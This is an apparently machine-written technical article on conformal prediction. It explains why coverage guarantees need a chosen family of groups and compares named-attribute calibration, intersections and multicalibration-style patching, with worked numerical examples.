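# Choosing the family of groups that a conditional coverage guarantee must hold over

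## What a coverage guarantee promises and why someone must choose the groups

Conformal prediction refers to statistical methods that turn a model's single best guess into a prediction set, a set of answers for one case that is meant to contain the true answer. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg, where that range is the prediction set. The system's operator chooses a coverage target, 1 − α, which is the promised share of cases whose prediction set contains the true answer, so α is the permitted miss rate. The method is appealing because this promise holds for any model, however poor, and for almost any kind of data.

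The promise is about an average over cases, though, and the average can be good while results for some kinds of patient are very bad. A stronger guarantee sets the same target for each group in a collection. Statisticians have known since 2012 that no method can do this usefully for every possible group, so someone has to choose which groups to include.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Vovk (2012) calls inductive conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. It has four steps.

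1. The developer fits a model on one part of the labelled data and holds back the rest, n cases, as the calibration set.
2. The developer picks a conformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for input x. For numerical answers a common score is the distance between y and the prediction. A larger score is a worse fit.
3. The developer scores every calibration case with its true answer, sorts the scores, and takes the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
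4. For a new input x, the system returns every answer y whose score s(x, y) does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 4 mmHg, the interval for every new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg. The rank is based on n + 1 cases, here 100, because the new case counts too. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the system returns every possible answer.

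The coverage argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new case's true score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability at least k/(n + 1). Step 3 sets k so that this fraction is at least 1 − α. The true answer is in the set exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, so coverage is at least 1 − α. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which limits how far it can exceed the target.

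The coverage guarantee holds however bad the model is. A bad model has large scores, which raise the threshold and make the prediction sets larger. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure.

The result is marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases. The probability also averages over calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. Vovk showed that with n calibration cases, the coverage from one particular calibration set falls short of the target by more than γ with probability at most e^(−2nγ²). With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, fewer than one calibration set in a hundred yields coverage below 85%. Enough calibration data makes a large shortfall very unlikely, but the guarantee still averages over inputs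 however much data is used.

### What the average leaves open

Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard. A single threshold serves all of them, and hard cases tend to have larger scores, so more of their true answers end up above it. Say the sets contain the true answer for 97.5% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. Then overall coverage is

0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90,

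which is exactly on target. Out of every 100 cases the system misses ten, and eight of those ten are hard. A patient with a hard case runs a 40% risk of a miss, sixteen times the risk of a patient with an easy one, under a nominal miss rate of 10%.

Vovk gives an example in which a 5% miss rate consists of 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that "both men and women can be unhappy" with the figure. Women can object because sets that never miss are probably larger than a 5% miss rate calls for, and larger sets carry less information. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage in the doctor's clinic could be zero for every patient under 25 if older patients made up the difference. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a commercial example, in which sets for how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target can meet the marginal guarantee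 while understating the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, which are presumably the ones a chemist cares about.

Coverage can be uneven even when the answer is equally hard to predict for every input. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, Lei and Wasserman (2012) give an example in which the input and the answer are independent standard normal variables, so the input carries no information about the answer. The sensible 90% prediction set is the same interval, about −1.64 to 1.64, for every input. But the region of the plane with the smallest area that holds 90% of the probability is a disc around the origin with a radius of about 2.15. Slices of the disc, used as prediction sets, are marginally valid, but they are too wide for inputs near zero and empty for inputs more than 2.15 from zero, where coverage is zero.

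When overall coverage is 1 − α, a group that makes up a share p of all cases can have coverage as low as 1 − α/p if everyone else has perfect coverage, and a group no larger than α can have none at all. At a 90% target, a fifth of the population can therefore have only 50% coverage, not far below the 60% in the example above. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, similarly proves that, for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of individual inputs have coverage of 1 − α/δ or better. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this guarantees only 50% coverage for four inputs in five.

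It is hard to measure how close real systems come to this floor. Colombo proposes measuring the variance of coverage across inputs, and found average values between 0.007 and 0.015 on four public datasets with a 95% target. Much of this variance may be noise, because Colombo estimates coverage at an input from its nearest neighbours and uses only as many neighbours as the logarithm of the sample size, which is a handful for a few thousand cases. With six neighbours, a method that had exactly 95% coverage everywhere would still show a variance of about 0.008 by chance (0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 6). Coverage is far easier to measure on a group large enough to contain hundreds of cases, which is one practical reason to state guarantees for groups.

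Group-conditional coverage is coverage that meets the target within each group of a stated family:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ g) ≥ 1 − α for every group g in G.

Here X is the input, Y the true answer, and C(X) the prediction set. G is the group family, the collection of groups that the guarantee must hold over, and these groups may overlap. If G contains only the easy cases and the hard cases, a developer can meet the guarantee by running step 3 separately in each group. The hard cases then get a higher threshold and larger sets, while the easy cases get a lower threshold and smaller sets.

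### From the average to every single input

The most demanding guarantee of all would give coverage of 1 − α at every input, so that the doctor's statement to each patient had the promised chance of being right given everything on that patient's chart. Gibbs and colleagues use an identity that puts this guarantee on one scale with the marginal one. Coverage equals 1 − α at every input if and only if

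E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every measurable f.

The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 when the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. The function f weights each case by its input, and practically any function a person could write down is measurable. The identity is therefore about the weighted average of the gap between actual and promised coverage, for every such f.

Both directions have short proofs. Let c(x) be the coverage at input x. Averaging over the answer first turns the left side into E[f(X)(c(X) − (1 − α))]. If c(x) is 1 − α everywhere, this is zero for every f. For the converse, let f(x) be the gap c(x) − (1 − α). The left side is then the average squared gap, which is zero only if the gap is zero at all inputs outside a set of probability zero.

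Requiring the identity only for functions f in a smaller collection F, called the function class, gives a weaker guarantee. The 80/20 example shows what different weights detect.

| Weight f(x) | What the identity then requires | Value in the 80/20 example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every case | Marginal coverage | 0 |
| 1 for hard cases, 0 for easy | Coverage on the hard group | 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.90) = −0.06 |
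| 1 for easy cases, 0 for hard | Coverage on the easy group | 0.8 × (0.975 − 0.90) = +0.06 |
| 2.5 for hard cases, 0.625 for easy | Coverage if hard cases became half of all cases | 0.7875 − 0.90 = −0.1125 |

With a constant f, the shortfall on the hard cases and the surplus on the easy ones cancel, so the problem is hidden. Group indicators, which equal 1 inside a group and 0 outside, separate the two. The last row applies the same mathematics to a change in the mix of cases, described by a non-negative weight. If the clinic began to see as many hard cases as easy ones, its coverage would drop to 78.75%.

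The guarantee gets stronger as F grows. If F contains only constants, the guarantee is marginal. Adding the indicators of a group family gives group-conditional coverage with equality, which rules out over-coverage as well as under-coverage. Adding smooth weights that favour the neighbourhood of one input or another strengthens the guarantee further. If F contains every measurable function, the guarantee holds at each input. Theoretical computer scientists call requirements of this form multi-accuracy. Gibbs and colleagues satisfy the requirement for a function class of finite dimension by fitting a threshold that varies with the input, but this approach does not extend in general to the class of all measurable functions.

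### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

Lei and Wasserman proved that guaranteeing coverage at every input makes prediction intervals uninformative, and Vovk built on the ideas in their proof to give his own version. Suppose a method uses a finite dataset and has coverage of at least 1 − α at essentially every input, for every distribution the data could have. Then wherever inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value has positive probability, the method returns intervals of infinite expected length. In classification, each label is in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and a 90% target the average set contains at least nine labels.

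Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. For any input x and any answer y, we can alter the true distribution P slightly so that the case drawn is (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise comes from P as before. Under the altered distribution, x has positive probability and its answer is always y. The guarantee covers this distribution too, so the set at x must include y with probability at least 1 − α. A dataset of n cases from the altered distribution differs from one drawn from P with probability at most nε. As ε shrinks to zero, this probability does too, so the set at x must also include y with probability at least 1 − α under P. Since y was arbitrary, every answer on the number line has at least that chance of being in the set.

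A method with this guarantee cannot give narrow sets on well-behaved data and wide ones only on strange data, because no finite dataset can rule out the strange spike at x. Any such method does no better than a recipe that ignores the data and returns all possible answers with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility result through the theory of statistical tests.

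Developers can get around this limit by making further assumptions. If an exact input recurs, as with a short questionnaire that has few possible response patterns, the developer can calibrate on the cases that share it. If the data follow a known model, such as a linear one with Gaussian noise, useful sets with coverage at every input exist. Under smoothness conditions, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches coverage at every input as the dataset grows without limit. These assumptions may be reasonable in a given application, but the guarantee then depends on them, and the data provide the least evidence about whether they hold at rare inputs, where a patient would most want to know.

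### Why "all groups above a certain size" fails too

A natural compromise is to give up on guaranteeing coverage for single inputs and guarantee it for every group that is not too small. Barber and colleagues formalize this by requiring coverage of at least 1 − α on every set of inputs that has probability at least δ, again for every distribution. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, any group making up at least a tenth of the patient population would get at least 95% coverage. This is attractive because nobody would have to choose the groups, only a value for δ.

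The guarantee is achievable, and their Lemma 1 gives the recipe: run any method with marginal coverage at the stricter level 1 − αδ. For any group g with probability at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss)
≥ P(miss and X ∈ g) = P(X ∈ g) · P(miss | X ∈ g)
≥ δ · P(miss | X ∈ g).

Dividing by δ gives a miss rate of at most α in the group. If the whole population has few enough misses, a group stays within this limit even if it contains all of them. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the stricter coverage level is 99.5%.

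This solution is crude because it makes the system more cautious with everyone, without identifying which patients are hard to predict. Their Theorem 2 shows that nothing much better exists. When inputs vary continuously, any method with the guarantee must return sets at least as long, on average, as the best version of this solution could achieve with full knowledge of the data's distribution. That best version may include an occasional empty set, which can save a little length. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) therefore describes such guarantees as a "trivial corollary" of ordinary unconditional prediction.

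How much longer the intervals become depends on the noise. If the answer equals some function of the input plus standard Gaussian noise, the shortest 95% interval is 3.92 units long and the shortest 99.5% interval is 5.61, an increase of 43%. Some users could accept that. Protecting every group of 1% instead of 10% raises the marginal level to 99.95% and the increase in length to 78%, and both increases are larger when the noise has heavier tails. The calibration set must also grow, because a finite threshold needs at least 19 cases at 95%, 199 at 99.5% and 1,999 at 99.95%. At this level of generality, no user can get sets that are wide for the hard cases and narrow for the easy ones, which was the reason for wanting more than a marginal guarantee.

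The problem is that the guarantee must hold for all groups. When inputs vary continuously, no two patients in a dataset have exactly the same chart, so any list of patients corresponds to some set of inputs, including the list of patients whose outcomes turned out to be surprising. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if coverage holds on every group of inputs with probability at least δ, it also holds on every event with probability at least δ, even an event defined by the answer. A good 95% interval fails this requirement because it has zero coverage on the 5% of cases that fall outside it. The family of all groups therefore includes groups that someone could identify only in hindsight, and to protect them the system must cover answers that hardly ever occur.

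### Three ways to choose a smaller family

Useful guarantees therefore require a restricted family. Lei and Wasserman's version divides the inputs into cells fixed beforehand and requires coverage in each. A single cell containing all inputs gives the marginal guarantee, and ever smaller cells approach coverage at each input. The impossibility proof does not apply to cells of positive probability, because the data contain repeated observations from them. For general families, Barber and colleagues show that whether a useful guarantee is possible depends on the family's richness, which they measure by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family can pick out points. Their theorems give no reason to prefer one workable family over another, for example if a hospital and a patients' association drew up different but feasible lists of a dozen groups. The literature offers three main approaches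 to making this choice.

A developer can fix the groups in advance from named attributes, such as age bands, sex or diagnosis. Anyone can read the list and object to it, but the guarantee does not apply to groups that nobody thought to name.

A developer can instead specify a function class and require the coverage target to hold on every subgroup that a function in the class can describe. The guarantee then applies to many more groups than a person could list, including overlapping ones, and the developer decides whom to protect by choosing which functions to include.

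The groups can also be left open at first, then derived from the data or chosen by an outside auditor or, in the theory of online prediction, by an adversary. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) motivates this by noting that the relevant groups are often unknown beforehand and may not match any predefined sensitive attributes.

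## Fixing the groups in advance from named attributes

The main attraction of building groups from named attributes is that people without statistical training can question the choice of groups. A hospital that wants 90% coverage for men, for women and for each of five age bands can list those groups before it calibrates anything. A patients' association can then notice that disability is missing and ask for it to be added.

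A hospital that commits to its list of groups before seeing any results cannot quietly drop the age band where coverage turned out worst. The proof also depends on fixing the groups in advance, because it treats a group's calibration cases and the new case as exchangeable, which can fail if someone drew the group's boundary after looking at the scores. The list can follow the categories in discrimination law, such as sex, race, age and disability. If the groups do not overlap, the guarantee within each one is as strong as the marginal guarantee and holds for any model and any population.

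### Separate calibration on disjoint groups

For groups that do not overlap, the developer repeats the calibration step in each. Vovk, Lindsay, Nouretdinov and Gammerman developed this method in *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, a working paper from the early 2000s. It is now called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the Dutch painter. A rule called the taxonomy puts every case in exactly one category, and the threshold for a new case comes only from calibration cases in the same category. The argument from ranks then applies inside each category. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, gives the strongest form of the result, which is that the miss rate in every category exactly equals the chosen rate if the method breaks ties between scores at random.

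*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) points out that a developer may use a different score, or even a different algorithm, in each category, and that cases have to be exchangeable only within their category. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a version in which each category also has its own target miss rate, so a hospital could promise 95% coverage for children and 90% for adults.

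A category can also depend on the label being predicted. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which documents a software library, reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which about 5% of prediction sets missed the true digit overall, as intended, but 11.7% missed it when it was a 5. The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each digit. The true digit of a new image is unknown, so the system compares each candidate digit's score with that digit's own threshold. For example, it includes 5 in the set if the score for 5 is no larger than the threshold computed from the calibration images of fives.

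In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) calibrated separately for each protected group and called the goal equalized coverage. The version they favour starts from two estimated quantiles instead of a single prediction, so interval length can vary within a group. For a 90% target, it has four steps.

1. On the training data, the developer fits one function that estimates the 5% quantile of the answer for each input and another that estimates the 95% quantile. Together they give a provisional interval.
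2. The developer scores each calibration case by how far its true answer lies outside the provisional interval. If the answer lies inside, the score is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer end.
3. In each group, the developer takes the score at rank 0.9(m + 1), rounded up, where m is the number of calibration cases in that group. This is the group's threshold.
4. For a new person, the system moves both ends of the provisional interval outwards by the threshold of that person's group, or inwards if the threshold is negative.

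Coverage in each group then has the same bounds as in ordinary split conformal prediction, with m in place of n. With 99 cases in a group and no tied scores, coverage is between 90% and 91%, averaged over calibration sets. The guarantee holds whether the developer trains one model on everybody or a separate model for each group.

Romano and colleagues tried the method on a 2016 survey of 15,656 people in the United States, predicting how much each person used medical services. They calibrated separately for the 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white respondents. The table compares separate calibration with a single threshold for everyone, using either the quantile score or a plain residual, which is the gap between the answer and one prediction. Lengths are on a logarithmic scale, and the figures are averages over 40 random splits of the data.

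| Score and threshold | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, one threshold for all | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.907 | 2.907 |
| Residual, one threshold per group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.738 | 3.150 |
| Quantile, one threshold for all | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.530 | 3.081 |
| Quantile, one threshold per group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.527 | 3.102 |

With the residual score and a single threshold, the intervals missed the true value for 12.9% of white respondents and 8.0% of the others. Using a separate threshold for each group closed that gap by making the intervals 8% longer for white respondents and 6% shorter for everyone else, so the average length hardly changed. All four rows use one model for everyone. Training a separate model for each group made the intervals slightly longer, presumably because each model had less data.

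Romano and colleagues argue that the unequal lengths, which some readers will see as unfair in themselves, show how much less precisely the model can predict for one group. They add that a decision maker who sees this difference has a reason to collect more data or look for better features.

Agreeing on an attribute does not fully determine the groups. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes comparing people whose true outcome is the same, so that heavy users of medical services, for example, would have equal coverage whatever their race. This is generally incompatible with equalized coverage. So even with race on the list, the hospital must still decide whether to compare everyone in each racial group or only those with similar outcomes.

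### Overlapping groups and the most conservative threshold

A 70-year-old woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of people over 65, which may need different thresholds. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group and give each person the largest threshold among their groups. The whole population always counts as one of the groups. They skip groups with too few calibration cases and use a slightly stricter rank than ordinary calibration. Coverage in every group of the required size is then at least the target, because no member gets a threshold below the one computed for that group.

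But coverage can end up well above the target. Suppose half the patients are women and half are over 65, with age and sex independent. The model's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mmHg for younger patients and from 0 to 20 mmHg for older patients, regardless of sex. The target is 90%, and the calibration set is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

- The over-65s need a threshold of 18, because 18/20 is 90%.
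- Women need a threshold of 16, which covers all the younger women and 16/20 = 80% of the older ones, or 90% on average.
- The whole population has the same age mix as the women, so its threshold is also 16.

Under the rule, older women get a threshold of 18 and younger women get 16. Coverage is 90% among older women and 100% among younger ones, so women as a group stand at 95%. The threshold of 16 was high enough to make up for extra misses among older women, but their own threshold of 18 already removes those misses. Thresholds of 18 for older patients and 9 for younger ones would have put both groups at exactly 90%, so younger women get intervals 78% longer than they need.

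*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in two experiments with a 90% target. In the first, ten yes-or-no features of synthetic data defined 20 overlapping groups, and each feature added a different amount of noise to the answer. The most conservative threshold led to coverage well above 90% in nearly every group, especially those with little noise. The second experiment predicted income from Californian census records, with five race categories and two sexes as the groups. The most conservative threshold again over-covered some groups by a wide margin, and it generally gave much larger prediction sets. The paper's own methods adjust the thresholds for all groups together, and their coverage in the synthetic task stayed within about one percentage point of the target.

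### When the mix of groups changes

Groups that divide the population without overlap, so that every case belongs to exactly one, have a further advantage. Let c₁, …, c_K be the coverage in each of K groups, and let q₁, …, q_K be the groups' shares of the cases that the system meets in use. Overall coverage in use is then

q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_K c_K.

Overall coverage is an average of the groups' coverage rates, weighted by their shares of cases, so if every group is at 90% or above, overall coverage is too, whatever the shares. The clinic whose coverage fell to 78.75% when hard cases became half of its cases would have stayed at 90% if it had calibrated easy and hard cases separately.

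The argument assumes that inputs and answers within each group still follow the same distribution as before. If the clinic starts taking much sicker over-65s from a nearby care home, the distribution within that group changes, and coverage among over-65s may fall.

Separate calibration also needs enough cases in every group. If a city has calibration data on only five pupils from each of 200 schools, no school has enough cases for a finite threshold at a 90% target, so every pupil would get a useless interval. But the city may only need the overall target to hold when the mix of schools changes, for instance because some schools joined the original survey more readily than others. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) proposes a single threshold for this purpose, computed from a weighted calibration set.

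If group k will make up a share q_k of future cases and has n_k calibration cases, each of those cases gets the weight q_k/n_k. The weights add up to 1 as long as every group has at least one calibration case. The developer sorts all the scores and takes the smallest one at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Overall coverage is then at least

1 − α − max(q_k/n_k),

where the maximum runs over the groups that have calibration cases. If all 200 schools are to count equally, each pupil has weight (1/200)/5 = 0.001, so coverage is at least 89.9%. If the city must estimate the shares from a sample of m people, the guarantee drops by a further 1/(m + 1) at most. This is a large improvement on an older bound for estimated weights, where the possible loss is of the order of √(K/n) for K groups and n calibration cases. When the number of groups grows in proportion to the data, that loss never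 shrinks.

When there are few groups, one tiny group can still pull coverage below its target. Bhattacharyya and Barber simulated a setting where one group had a single calibration case and every other group had 100. Coverage fell about as far below the 80% target as it did when every group had only one case. They designed the simulation to be as hard as possible, and the shortfall disappeared as the number of groups grew.

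Because everyone gets the same threshold, the method does not require knowing a new case's group. For the same reason, it does nothing to equalize coverage between groups. In the clinic with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, the weighted threshold might cover 99% of the easy cases and 81% of the hard ones and still count as successful.

### Fairness gerrymandering

The main objection to short lists of attributes comes from research on classifiers. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that gives a favourable label only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get the label, so checking one attribute at a time shows perfect equality, even though no black woman or white man gets it. They call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral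 districts to fix a result, though they note that it can also arise by accident.

Coverage can fail in the same way. In this table, each combination of age and sex makes up a quarter of the patients.

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Women | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Both sexes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All four single-attribute groups have exactly the promised 10% miss rate, but every miss falls on an older man or a younger woman. Patients in either of these two subgroups have a 20% chance of a miss.

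Taking the most conservative threshold may not help. Suppose errors follow one distribution in the two cells with 80% coverage and another in the two cells with 100%. Men, women, younger patients and older patients then each have half their members in each kind of cell, so all four groups produce the same threshold as the whole population, and coverage in the cells stays at 80% and 100%.

With two evenly split attributes, 80% is the lowest coverage any cell can have while all four groups stay at 90%. With more attributes, the lowest possible coverage is worse. If k yes-or-no attributes are independent and evenly split, half of all misses can fall on people who have none of the attributes and half on people who have all of them. Every single-attribute group contains exactly one of these two cells, so it has half the population and half the misses, and its coverage is 1 − α. But each of the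 two cells holds only 1/2^k of the population and has misses equal to α/2 of the population, so its coverage is 1 − α·2^(k−1). At a 90% target, this is 60% with three attributes and 20% with four. With five, the two cells together are too small to hold all the misses, so both can have zero coverage.

Kearns and colleagues report similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which several common techniques for making classifiers fairer often satisfied their fairness constraint on single attributes but violated it substantially on intersections of those attributes. These findings make a checkerboard in coverage plausible but are not direct evidence of one, because they concern how often classifiers give a label or make an error.

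### Adding every intersection

The obvious fix is to add the intersections to the list. Kearns and colleagues mention a precedent in Facebook's rules on hate speech, which protected black women as a group because they protected both race and gender. Combining k yes-or-no attributes in every possible way gives 2^k cells that do not overlap, so a developer can calibrate each one separately instead of using the most conservative threshold. This also solves the checkerboard problem. The coverage of a union of cells is a weighted average of the cells' coverage, so a guarantee in every cell also holds for women, older women, and any other group made up of whole cells.

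The price is the number of cells. The next table assumes independent, evenly split attributes, 10,000 calibration cases and a 90% target.

| Attributes | Cells | Average calibration cases per cell | Lowest possible cell coverage if only single attributes are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 60% |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 20% |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0% |

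The reply seems to work for up to five attributes, because the developer can calibrate in every cell. The last column shows how much protection that gives. With ten attributes, about a third of the cells would, by chance, have fewer than the nine calibration cases needed for a finite threshold. Real attributes are split much less evenly, so many cells would be empty even with fewer than ten attributes. Facebook's policy named eight kinds of attribute, and several, such as religion and national origin, have far more than two values.

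The growth in the number of cells is a real statistical problem for a guarantee that promises the same coverage in small cells as in large ones. Kearns and colleagues do not regard the number of groups as a large statistical obstacle, because estimating 2^k averages to within an error ε takes only on the order of k/ε² cases. That is true of averages over the whole population, such as the share of all people who are in a given cell and whose prediction set misses. Estimating coverage within a cell requires dividing that share by the cell's size, which magnifies the error. A cell that holds one person in 1,024 makes up slightly less than 0.1% of the population, so an estimate of its misses with an error of 0.1 percentage points of the population could not distinguish full coverage in the cell from none.

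In practice, developers merge small categories or leave them out. The census data that Jung and colleagues used had nine codes for race, and they dropped the four with the least data from their list of groups. People in those four categories were still included in the groups for men and women, but they had no guarantee based on race. Merging has a similar drawback, because a merged group can meet the target on average while one of the categories in it does not. The smallest populations are the most likely to be merged or dropped, and they are often the ones with the least training data.

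### Missing, wrong and uninformative attributes

A guarantee for groups defined by a protected attribute requires data that records the attribute. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used where nobody has collected it, and that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to know or use it. They argue that not knowing the attribute can itself cause harm. Their example, taken from other researchers, is that a woman is usually less likely to go on to commit a violent crime than a man with a similar criminal record. A risk score that ignores sex can therefore overstate the risk that women pose, and some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason.

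Sometimes the developer knows the attribute for the calibration cases but not for new ones, for example when volunteers in a study gave their race but the hospital's records omit it. A cautious developer could then use the largest group threshold for everyone. In the survey of medical services, every respondent would get roughly the interval that white respondents needed. With the residual score, this would make intervals for non-white respondents about 15% longer than necessary. Bhattacharyya and Barber's weighted threshold avoids this extra length, but it guarantees only the overall coverage target.

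If the attribute is missing for some people in both datasets, the developer can treat "not recorded" as its own category. Coverage then meets the target overall for people with no record, but it may still fall short for the women among them.

Wrong records are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital calibrates separately on smokers and non-smokers, going by what patients report. A tenth of the reported non-smokers do smoke, and coverage is 95% for the true non-smokers and 45% for the rest. The group as recorded has

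0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90,

which is exactly on target. The guarantee is about the attribute as it appears in the data, and a mislabelled tenth of a group could have no coverage at all without breaking it. Even this much requires the hospital to record the attribute in the same way throughout. If it checks smoking status with a blood test for calibration and relies on self-report afterwards, the people behind the label "non-smoker" change, and the guarantee may fail for the recorded group too.

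An attribute can also be complete and correct but unrelated to where the model makes mistakes. In the clinic with 80% easy and 20% hard cases, suppose hard cases are equally common and equally hard among men and women. Calibrating separately by sex then produces two identical thresholds, and coverage on the hard cases stays at 60%, even though both sexes have the promised 90%.

The survey of medical services suggests that a better score can partly replace the list of groups. With the quantile score, which lets intervals vary with each person's age, health and insurance, a single threshold gave 90.5% coverage for non-white respondents and 89.4% for white ones, leaving a gap of about one percentage point for separate calibration by race to correct. This is one dataset, and a single threshold does not guarantee similar coverage across groups in another. Romano and colleagues also broke their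 results down only by race, so their results do not show how coverage varied with health status or poverty, although the data included both. If the hard cases are mostly people with several chronic illnesses, calibrating by race or sex will not find them unless chronic illness is also on the list.

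## Covering every subgroup that a function class can describe

A clinic would add chronic illness to its list of groups only if it already suspected the problem. It can instead define a large class of groups by a rule, such as "every group that three yes-or-no questions can pick out", and require the coverage target to hold for all of them.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) argued for this approach in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which addresses the related problem of predicting probabilities. They imagine a lender whose algorithm estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a mortgage. Members of one disadvantaged community are unlikely to repay on average, so the algorithm focuses on learning about other people, which is more profitable, and gives everyone in the community the same low estimate. If a fifth of the members would repay with probability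 90% and the rest with probability 15%, the average is 30%. Predicting 30% for every member is then correct for the community as a whole, but the qualified fifth are still denied loans.

No one could have listed "the qualified members" beforehand, because finding them is the lender's job. Requiring accuracy on every possible subset would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a dispute in which an auditor, after the outcomes are in, points to a group that did better than predicted. The algorithm may have neglected these people, or they may just have been lucky. The paper's compromise is to hold the developer responsible for every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data at hand, and only for those groups.

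### Computationally identifiable groups

A group is computationally identifiable, relative to a class of computations, if some computation in the class can determine from a person's recorded data whether that person belongs to the group. For example, the class could be decision trees of depth 3. Such a tree classifies each person using at most three yes-or-no questions, and each question can depend on the earlier answers. The first question might be whether a patient is over 65. For patients over 65, the second question is whether they have kidney disease. For the rest, the remaining questions are whether they take more than five medicines and, if so, whether they live alone. The group could consist of the patients over 65 with kidney disease and the younger patients who take more than five medicines and live alone.

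With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 194 billion ways to choose the questions and final verdicts of such a tree (20 × 19² × 18⁴ × 2⁸), although many of them describe the same group. A tree can pick out the group of older men and younger women, which groups defined by a single attribute missed, by asking only about age and sex. The groups can overlap in any way, and they need not mention a protected attribute. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as a side benefit, since singling people out by sensitive attributes is illegal in some contexts.

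Multicalibration requires that, for every group in the class above a minimum size and every predicted value v, the true average probability among the group's members who receive the prediction v is within a small tolerance of v. If a tree that uses job history and missed rent picks out the qualified fifth, the lender's 30% prediction fails because the true average there is 90%. Multi-accuracy, the weaker requirement behind the weighted identity for coverage, requires only that predictions be right on average over each group, so errors at different predicted values can cancel.

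Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can correct any existing predictor until it is multicalibrated, while raising its average squared error by at most a small multiple of the tolerance. If the corrections are large, the error falls.

### Patching the threshold

Jung and colleagues carry the idea over to prediction sets by letting the threshold f(x) vary with the input. Their strongest requirement, multivalid coverage, is

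P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ g, f(X) = τ) = 1 − α for every group g and every threshold value τ.

The condition on τ rules out the useless method that returns every possible answer 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. This method meets the target on every group, but its coverage is 100% at the highest threshold and zero at the lowest, so it fails the multivalid test.

Their algorithm for multivalid coverage repeatedly patches an initial threshold function.

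1. The developer rounds the thresholds to a finite grid of levels.
2. For every pair of a group and a level, the developer multiplies the share of calibration cases in the pair by the squared gap between their coverage and the target.
3. If these products are small enough in total for every group, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise the developer takes the pair with the largest product, shifts the threshold for exactly those cases so that their coverage comes as close as possible to the target, and returns to step 2.

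In the earlier example with age and sex, errors range up to 10 mmHg for younger patients and 20 mmHg for older ones. The listed groups are women, over-65s and everyone, and the procedure starts with a threshold of 16 mmHg for all patients.

| Stage | Threshold, younger | Threshold, older | Worst pair | Coverage in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 | Over-65s at level 16 | 80% |
| After one patch | 16 | 18 | Everyone at level 16 | 100% |
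| After two patches | 9 | 18 | None | 90% throughout |

Taking the most conservative threshold left younger women with a threshold of 16. Patching lowers it to 9, even though "younger patients" is not on the list. After the first patch, younger patients are the only ones still at 16, so the condition on the threshold separates them from the rest.

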